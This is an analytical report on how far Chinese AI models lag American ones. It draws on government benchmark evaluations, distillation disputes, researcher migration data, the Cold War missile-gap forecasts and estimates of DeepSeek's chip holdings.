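The next big Chinese release, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), came out in June. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking separately and estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten through most of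 2025.

| Chinese model | Type of test | Months behind | Tester or analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 | Raschka |

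How far Chinese models lag may depend more on the length of the task than on its subject. The GLM-5.3 figure for hacking in October, six to seven months, is longer than the average general gap of four months, or eight ECI points, that Epoch AI found between January and May 2026. That suggests Chinese models are weaker at hacking than at other work, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on UK AISI's 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to a model 4.3 months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

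The measured gap also seems to depend on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This suggests that the lower figures in the table somewhat understate the gap. For tasks nobody has been able to practice, six months or more is probably a better guess than three.

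User preferences produce another ranking. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, users of the comparison site Arena preferred it to the leading American models for building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American officials had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Within a week, government testers had found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. Both results can be right, because building an attractive web page and writing a working attack on a browser require different abilities.

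### What the government evaluations measured

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international AI competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Through these evaluations, the American government therefore publishes official estimates of one part of national standing. The table gives some of the scores from the GLM-5.2 evaluation, in percent. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were on public sale at the time, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations.

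| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
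| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The last two rows give almost no evidence of who is ahead, since every model gets nearly everything right. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's. On PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not published, they are five times GLM-5.2's. If each benchmark were a single task on CAISI's scale, the first difference would be about 60 points and the second about 280.

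Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. One possible explanation is that Z.ai tuned the model to well-known tests, or that its training data included answers to them. Another is that the model is worse at rewriting a whole program than at repairing one fault, which is a different task. One private benchmark is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

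CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models achieved this in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

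K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into. K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, and the testers give it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire summarized the findings as a lag of about six months.

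CAISI's official purposes include advancing American leadership in AI, so it is not neutral, which is a reason to check its results against those of other evaluators. On GLM-5.2's hacking ability, the results agree well. UK AISI's narrow tests matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI's did. CAISI also downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

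### How the testing conditions change a score

Small choices by the tester can raise or lower a score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. The same model scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of July 8 and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. Differences this small do not matter when the leader scores 57%, but they could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

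A model's score also depends on how much work the tester lets it do. Testers limit the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed the equivalent of a million output tokens per PortBench task. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price for that model as $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens, so a similar budget would cost about $10. The network attack had a limit of 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $1,000 at these prices. A government that badly wanted a result could spend far more. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

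A low price per token does not always mean a low cost per task. K3.1 Pro's tokens cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, but a task would cost the same if K3.1 Pro needed twice as many. Benchmark scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country could run. If American and Chinese models were equally good and needed the same chips, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies as China on the chips inside its borders, judging by Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of world compute. It is also hard to estimate a model's training compute from its ability. Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

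An overall score can also hide large differences between models on particular tasks, even within one field. CAISI found that Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 at repairing reported software faults (87% to 81%), but GPT-5.5 scored higher at rewriting programs in another language (78% to 61%).

Both of those models are American, but the same thing could happen in a comparison between countries. A Chinese model three months behind on a general index could be level with its American rivals at designing chips and a year behind at AI research. Officials who care about a specific use, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, would have to test for that use, which they can do with an open-weight model.

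### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies allegedly distilling American models without permission.

A model distilled from a stronger one can come close to it on one benchmark and fall far behind on a harder one. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on the MATH benchmark, against R1's 97%, but only 29% on the harder AIME problems, against R1's 80%. A rival that had tested the small model only on MATH would have thought it nearly as good as R1.

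The same analysis estimates that distillation could let a developer reach similar ability with several times less compute. Distillation needs little data. About four billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage in compute that many Chinese developers face. Models learn much of their reasoning ability through trial and error, and developers have to build the systems for that themselves.

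American officials think distillation explains a lot of China's progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint November report that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's poor hacking results as support for this accusation. They are weak support, because a company that put little effort into training its model to hack would get the same results.

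Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits its own changes to the model's design. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng, adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though American companies had by then tightened their defenses against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without distilling American models. But some distillation may have got past the defenses, and Moonshot could have kept using outputs it had already collected. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as the old base with much more trial-and-error training, which fits Moonshot's account reasonably well.

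How a model gained an ability matters less for estimating a country's current standing than for forecasting it. A model that can write an attack is equally dangerous whether or not it was distilled. But if Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, their lag should grow when American companies cut off access or stop releasing their best models. The lag should not grow for that reason if they rely mostly on their own methods. One release since the defenses went up is not enough to show which is true.

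### Models that have not been released

A released model shows the least that its developer can do. Success on a task proves the model can do it, but failure may only mean that the tester used a bad prompt or too small a budget. The developer may also have a better model that nobody outside has tried. Raschka cautions that the three-month figure has this limitation, since developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

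The effect on the gap is easy to write down:

Gap between internal models = gap between released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

Each delay is the time between reaching an ability internally and releasing a model that has it. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 60 days and Moonshot had held K3.1 Pro for 15, the 52-day gap between the releases would mean a 97-day gap between the internal models. If Anthropic had released its model at once and Moonshot had waited 120 days, Moonshot would have reached the ability 68 days before Anthropic. China's shortage of chips makes that unlikely, but the benchmark scores alone don't rule it out.

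Developers keep these delays mostly secret, and public dates give only a few hints. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access because of the model's ability to hack. In June, about two months later, it launched Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards, describing it as a model of the same class. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include this kind of delay in a mathematical model of an AI race.

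Public dates for Chinese developers show a different delay, between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot took 11 days with K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. None of these dates shows how long the companies had been using the models internally.

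Developers and governments sometimes disclose results from models that the public cannot use. CAISI's public table, for example, let readers in Beijing see the scores of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench the restricted model was about 16 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best of the public models in the table, so an estimate based only on public models would have missed that lead. GPT-5.5 did better on CTF-Archive, however, so a restricted model is not necessarily ahead on every benchmark.

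Anthropic published a more striking result on December 2, 2026: a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An internal model had found the argument. Rivals learned that Anthropic had an unreleased model capable of at least one piece of very hard mathematics, but not how many other problems it had failed to solve, how much compute it had used or whether it was equally good at anything else. Companies choose which successes to announce, so such results show an internal model's best performance rather than its typical performance.

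Scores for restricted models can also affect the estimated lag. The House report cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. A month later, Epoch AI still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, based on an index of several hacking benchmarks. The committees' conclusion sounds more dramatic than the evidence behind it, because the two estimates of the lag differ by only a month or two and the committees were arguing for new measures against Chinese models.

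### Open-weight and closed developers

Publishing the weights makes a model much easier to assess. A rival government can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes without revealing its tests to the developer. It can give the model better tools or train it further on the task in question. It can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, at a cost of a few thousand dollars according to the House report. With enough work, the government can get close to this particular model's full capability.

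Even then, the result is only a lower bound on the developer's capability. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Maier notes that the company did this before publishing the weights. Moonshot must therefore have had a version that was better at hacking than the one it released. A tester might recover some of the lost ability with further training, but could not be sure of recovering all of it.

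A closed model is harder to test because testers must send every question through the developer's service. The developer can refuse requests, close accounts and change the model without notice. CAISI, which tests models for the American government, avoided some of these limits in the comparison with GLM-5.2 by using versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. Chinese testers would normally have only the public versions, so they could underestimate American models in the areas where the safeguards are strictest.

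So Washington can examine China's released models more thoroughly than Beijing can examine America's, while the reverse is true of data centers. This advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases, and according to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If that happened, American analysts could still benchmark the closed models through any service they could buy, but they could not inspect the weights. The House report also has a classified annex, so American officials have some evidence about Chinese AI that the public does not, but the public part does not indicate whether any of it concerns unreleased models.

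## What do the movements and publications of researchers reveal?

Benchmarks reveal little about unreleased models, and less about the methods used to build them. The people who know those methods are easier to observe because they sign papers, list their employers online and change jobs. Analysts can therefore estimate how many strong researchers a country has, where they trained and where they work now. These estimates are good evidence of the size and origin of a research base, but poor evidence of the quality of its unpublished methods.

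### Counting the authors of leading papers

Most counts of AI researchers begin with NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in the field. In 2025, its organizers accepted 5,823 of more than 21,000 submitted papers. Analysts take a sample of the authors and check their LinkedIn pages or personal websites to find where they earned their first degree, attended graduate school and work now. The country of the first degree is a rough substitute for nationality.

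The think tank MacroPolo developed this method and applied it to the conferences of 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) still ranked the United States as the top place for leading researchers to work. Two groups have since repeated the count for 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers about 40% of that year's 25,677 authors. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. In the table, the 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and the 2022 figures from the Carnegie Endowment.

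| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

Both 2025 counts put China ahead, but they differ by up to six points. They also conflict on whether American institutions now rely more on graduates of Chinese universities. These graduates made up 38% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the share then rose by four points, whereas The Economist's figure of roughly 35% would mean a small fall. A change of a few points in these studies may therefore be noise,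 but the share of authors working in China rose by at least ten points, which is too much to dismiss as noise.

The Carnegie Endowment credits the United States with a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China with a net loss of 1,729. The US gain appears to be the result of decades of migration, and neither figure can be the number of people who moved that year. The sample had 10,280 people, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article about the study. About 34% of them work in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, a difference of roughly 2,160 people, which is close to the reported gain.

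Although the American share fell, the number of authors at American institutions rose because the conference grew. Scaling up MacroPolo's sample suggests that there were about 3,200 in 2019, and the figure for 2025 is about 8,700.

A broader definition of a researcher makes China's lead look far larger. 凤凰网 reports that the data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. Among NeurIPS authors the ratio is about 1.2 to one. Students may explain part of the difference, since they make up 47% of the Chinese group in Digital Science's data and about 30% of the Western group.

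### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research publications that records the institutions authors give on their papers. Of the 201 with listed affiliations, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had an American affiliation at some point, usually for just one year.

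The Hoover Institution extended its study in June 2026 to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 53.5% had purely Chinese careers, almost the same share as before. This supports the study's main claim that China can now train researchers for a leading laboratory without sending them abroad.

The growth from 223 to 356 authors is a weaker measure of DeepSeek's present size, because the list keeps people who have left. The 31 people who signed all five early papers also signed both later ones. This is a better sign of stability, although a paper can credit someone for work done before they left.

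Tracing authors often goes wrong when people share a name. Chinese names written in Latin letters lose the characters that would tell many of them apart. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested two databases on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. OpenAlex listed one "zhang, zhiguo" with three unrelated sets of institutions, who was probably three people. As recently as May 2026, a user reported that OpenAlex seemed to have merged an author with a biomedical researcher (Augustyn, *Significant errors in author information*, 2026).

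The DeepSeek data appear to contain the same error. Zegart and Johnston list the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. They also list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka as current employers of people who had just written DeepSeek papers. Mixing in a namesake's record can take a researcher out of the group with purely Chinese careers but can't put one into it, so the true share who never left may be higher than 55%. Missing records have the opposite effect, since someone who studied abroad without publishing there would appear never to have left.

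The finding that most of DeepSeek's American-trained researchers went home has a different problem, because everyone in the sample had worked on papers for a Chinese company. The Hoover Institution reports that 70.3% of the authors with international careers ended up in China, but a sample chosen this way can't show how many Chinese researchers leave the United States. To find that out, Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions, and looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

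Researchers' publication records also do not show how good their unpublished methods are. Zegart and Johnston compared the h-indexes of DeepSeek's authors with those of the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. A person's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. The median was 7 at DeepSeek and 6 at OpenAI. Yet OpenAI had developed the method behind o1 first, and its rivals spent months reproducing it.

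### Technical reports, job advertisements and patents

DeepSeek's technical reports are a well-documented example of what a laboratory can reveal about its work. The May 2024 report on its V2 model credited 107 people with research and engineering. The December 2024 report on V3 credited 150, 40% more.

The reports also gave early signs of where the company was heading. In June 2024 DeepSeek described a version of V2 trained on a further six trillion tokens to improve its coding and mathematics. This was a large commitment, since V2 itself had used 8.1 trillion. All four of the report's core contributors were later among the 18 core contributors to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. A rival reading the June report could have seen that the company was serious about mathematics and code, and which researchers to watch, but could not have known that R1 would succeed.

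The V3 report even allows a check on the compute DeepSeek used. A common rule of thumb is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × number of training tokens

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s. These figures imply that the chips ran at about a sixth of their top 8-bit speed. That is plausible for a large training run, so the figures are consistent with each other. However, they exclude the experiments before the final run, and they don't show how many chips DeepSeek had, which was later disputed.

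Job advertisements can give earlier warning, because a company advertises for the skills it wants before it hires people who have them. A sudden run of openings for chip designers at a model developer would suggest that it wanted its own chips. But companies can write vague advertisements, recruit privately or never fill the posts. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) acknowledges that demand for AI talent is hard to assess even in the United States. Patents contain more technical detail but arrive late, since patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing. By then, several newer models will usually have come out. Companies can also keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them.

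### How know-how travels

Epoch AI describes three ways methods spread between laboratories: researchers gossip, researchers change employers, or outsiders reconstruct a method from public information. Merely knowing that something works can help a great deal. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

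Researchers who change employers can spread knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Counting him as one returnee in ten would greatly understate his importance, though nobody can measure how much of Moonshot's success comes from what he learned in the United States.

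Kaiming He moved in the other direction, from China to the United States. At Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, he worked on ResNet, a neural network design that influenced almost all of today's generative models. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. But his team had published ResNet, so American laboratories could use it before he moved.

More researchers are returning to China. The Economist finds that in 2025, 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone back, up from 12% in 2019. Pay is still higher in the United States. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living.

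Copying also takes time and compute. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might still need about three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that learning from others doesn't spare them most of the trial and error.

### Restrictions on travel

On September 15, 2026, China introduced exit bans for people whom officials consider a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) adds that the rules can keep engineers, company founders and specialists in the country. The rules also cover people who break technology export rules. *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey)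 reports that analysts worry about how broad the new rules are.

Leading AI researchers in China face tighter limits on foreign travel. Senior staff at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's permission even for short private trips, and their spouses and children now need it too, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor. The stated aim is to stop information from leaking abroad.

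American restrictions mostly keep Chinese researchers out. A 2020 order bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Several Chinese researchers and engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officials had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew.

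Both countries' restrictions raise the share of Chinese graduates who work in China, regardless of what the graduates prefer. Carnegie's 2025 figure of 69% predates the September rules. If the next count is 75%, analysts will find it harder to tell whether more graduates wanted to work in China or fewer were able to leave.

The restrictions may also make Chinese laboratories harder for outsiders to understand, since researchers who stay home have fewer chances to talk to foreign colleagues. American laboratories are more exposed. For every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States. This ratio doesn't show that many of them pass on secrets, and many of the high-profile American cases against Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation.

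### When researchers stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded, correctly, that the work had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. The missing papers were good evidence because physicists normally published such work quickly.

How much a drop in publishing reveals depends on how likely it would be without a secret project:

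New odds of a secret project = old odds × (chance of silence with a secret project ÷ chance of silence without one)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has a secret government project, and that such a project would silence it 90% of the time. If laboratories without one go silent only 5% of the time, silence raises the 10% to 67%. If they go silent 60% of the time, it rises only to about 14%. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

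AI laboratories today are closer to the second case, because they have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their methods from competitors. Researchers may also publish less because they have moved from universities to companies. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 people still at American institutions, 41 of whom now work for companies. Others may have moved to working on products, or may describe their work in blog posts that a conference count leaves out.

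An institution can fall in a publication ranking without publishing less. Google led the NeurIPS count for 2022, and Peking University led it for 2025. Google may have become more secretive, or Peking University may have overtaken it while Google published as much as before.

The Economist points out that secrecy may also distort the national comparison. America's best researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little, while Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, so NeurIPS counts may understate America's strength. An analyst could learn more by following individual researchers. If several specialists in one subject stopped publishing at the same time but stayed with the same employer, that would be better evidence of secret work than a fall in a company's total number of papers.

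### How much this adds to chip counts and benchmarks

Counts of researchers are little help in judging who is ahead today. China has more NeurIPS authors than the United States but only about a seventh as much compute within its borders, and its released models are months behind. Epoch AI argues that compute matters most, partly because researchers need it to test their ideas and partly because the companies with the most compute can also pay for the best people.

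The counts are more useful for explaining China's position and forecasting how it might change. China's large number of researchers is one likely reason its models are only months behind despite its shortage of chips, although distillation may be another. The number of researchers also changes more slowly than the stock of chips. A change in export policy could bring China millions of chips within a year, and judging by the counts, it already has many people who could use them.

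## How accurate have outside estimates of a rival's strength been?

Outside analysts have usually been fairly good at counting what they can see, and much worse at judging what a rival could do with it or planned to do next. Few of their estimates can be tested, because that requires the true figure to come out later. In the best-documented case, from the Cold War, American forecasts of Soviet missiles were more than a hundred times too high.

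An estimate can go wrong in three ways. An analyst can miscount, for instance by estimating that a laboratory has 50,000 chips when it has 20,000. Better images mainly reduce this kind of error. An analyst with the right count can still overestimate or underestimate the capability of a model trained on those chips. And an analyst who gets both right can still misread the rival's intentions, such as whether it plans to build more.

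### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested the first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket that October. American intelligence agencies set out their joint judgments in National Intelligence Estimates, which the government has since declassified.

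| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | September 1961 |
| Now believed true | 4 | September 1961 |

The last row counts the operational launchers at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Including the pads at the test site in Kazakhstan, which crews could also have used in a war, would raise the figure to about six.

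In 1958 nobody in Washington had seen a deployed Soviet ICBM, so analysts estimated how many the Soviet Union could build if it gave the program high priority, and assumed that it would. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had found no launch sites beyond the test site, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights stopped after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The agencies disagreed about what this incomplete evidence meant. In June 1961 the Air Force, which was building America's own ICBMs, thought the joint estimate was too low, while the Army and Navy thought it was too high.

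The Corona satellites largely settled the argument. They returned their first film in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the Soviet Union to cut their estimate of its ICBMs to between 10 and 25. The Soviet R-7 missile was so large that it needed a big launch pad and a railway line, which made its launch sites easy to spot. The new estimate was still 2.5 to 6 times the true number. But the United States already had several dozen ICBMs, so the analysts were now right about which country was ahead.

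The 1958 forecast failed mainly because the analysts had not expected Soviet leaders to build very few R-7s and wait for a better missile. The leaders did so because the R-7 was slow to fuel and expensive to base.

Satellites did not make American analysts much better at predicting such choices. In September 1962, a special U.S. intelligence estimate judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Less than a month later, a U-2 photographed them. In 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that the Soviet Union was not trying to match the American missile force, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. American satellites counted the new silos well during construction, but the long-range forecasts were usually too low. Forecasts of Chinese chip production carry a similar risk when they start from factory capacity.

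### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek is the main test case in AI, because in early 2025 outsiders published estimates of how many chips it had, and a leaked transcript later gave a figure from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model reports 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 H800s the company used. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. The same work would have taken 10,000 chips less than 12 days, so the paper gives a minimum for DeepSeek's stock of chips but no maximum.

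| Source | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| V3 paper, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s, for one training run | 2,000 |
| Alexandr Wang, January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, early 2025 | 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s | 28,000 |
| Leaked transcript, May 2026 | "H-series" equivalents | 20,000 |

Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* helped to spread the claim. The breakdown in the third row comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. It also totals 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but 30,000 of them are H20s, which count for only about 0.15 H100e each. SemiAnalysis described the H20s as on order, and it believed that DeepSeek shared the chips with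 its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. The A100 count had the firmest basis, since the Financial Times had reported that High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022.

The transcript is weak evidence for an exact number. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces it from a PDF dated May 20, 2026 that circulated online. The text was produced with speech recognition and edited with AI, and the editors warn that names and numbers may be wrong. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused its fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of comments to investors. The report makes it likely that a meeting took place and that someone leaked what was said, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 20,000.

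If the transcript is accurate, the early estimates were probably too high. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that most of the 20,000 chips had arrived in the previous two months. That would mean DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026, whereas SemiAnalysis had credited it with 20,000 H100s and H800s more than a year earlier. The figures may not be comparable, since Liang could have left out High-Flyer's chips or the older ones. It is also unclear which H-series chip he meant. If he meant the H20, the total would be only about 3,000 H100 equivalents.

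Wang's estimate of 50,000 H100s was too high, since even SemiAnalysis's list comes to little more than half that. SemiAnalysis seems to have had the right order of magnitude, and its claim that DeepSeek had some banned chips looks more plausible now. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out Liang's remark in the transcript that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

DeepSeek's account of its training run has held up best. American researchers reproduced part of the results, which some commentators called Chinese propaganda. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of DeepSeek's techniques make sense only for chips with slow connections between them, and slow connections are the H800's main weakness.

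People can also introduce large errors when they repeat a number. The summary that 虎嗅网 attached to the transcript's web page gives 20,000 as the figure for China, but Liang was describing one company. A reader who believed the summary would put China's compute at less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e.

Liang was also an outsider in judging American companies. Zhang reports that DeepSeek believes it gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading American companies' compute. If Liang was comparing total stocks of chips, that understates the gap, because by late May 2026 the four working buildings at Stargate Abilene alone had about 25 times DeepSeek's 20,000 chips. DeepSeek also estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind, though its V4 Pro model had been only two to eight months behind in outside tests. Liang may have been allowing for unreleased American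 models, or may have wanted to persuade investors that DeepSeek needed money for chips.

### Why the January 2025 release was a surprise

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek's V3 paper, which reported the chip-hours and cost of training, had been public for about a month. CSIS argues that the low cost fitted existing trends, since Epoch AI estimates that improved methods were already cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. People were surprised that a Chinese laboratory had kept up with the trend.

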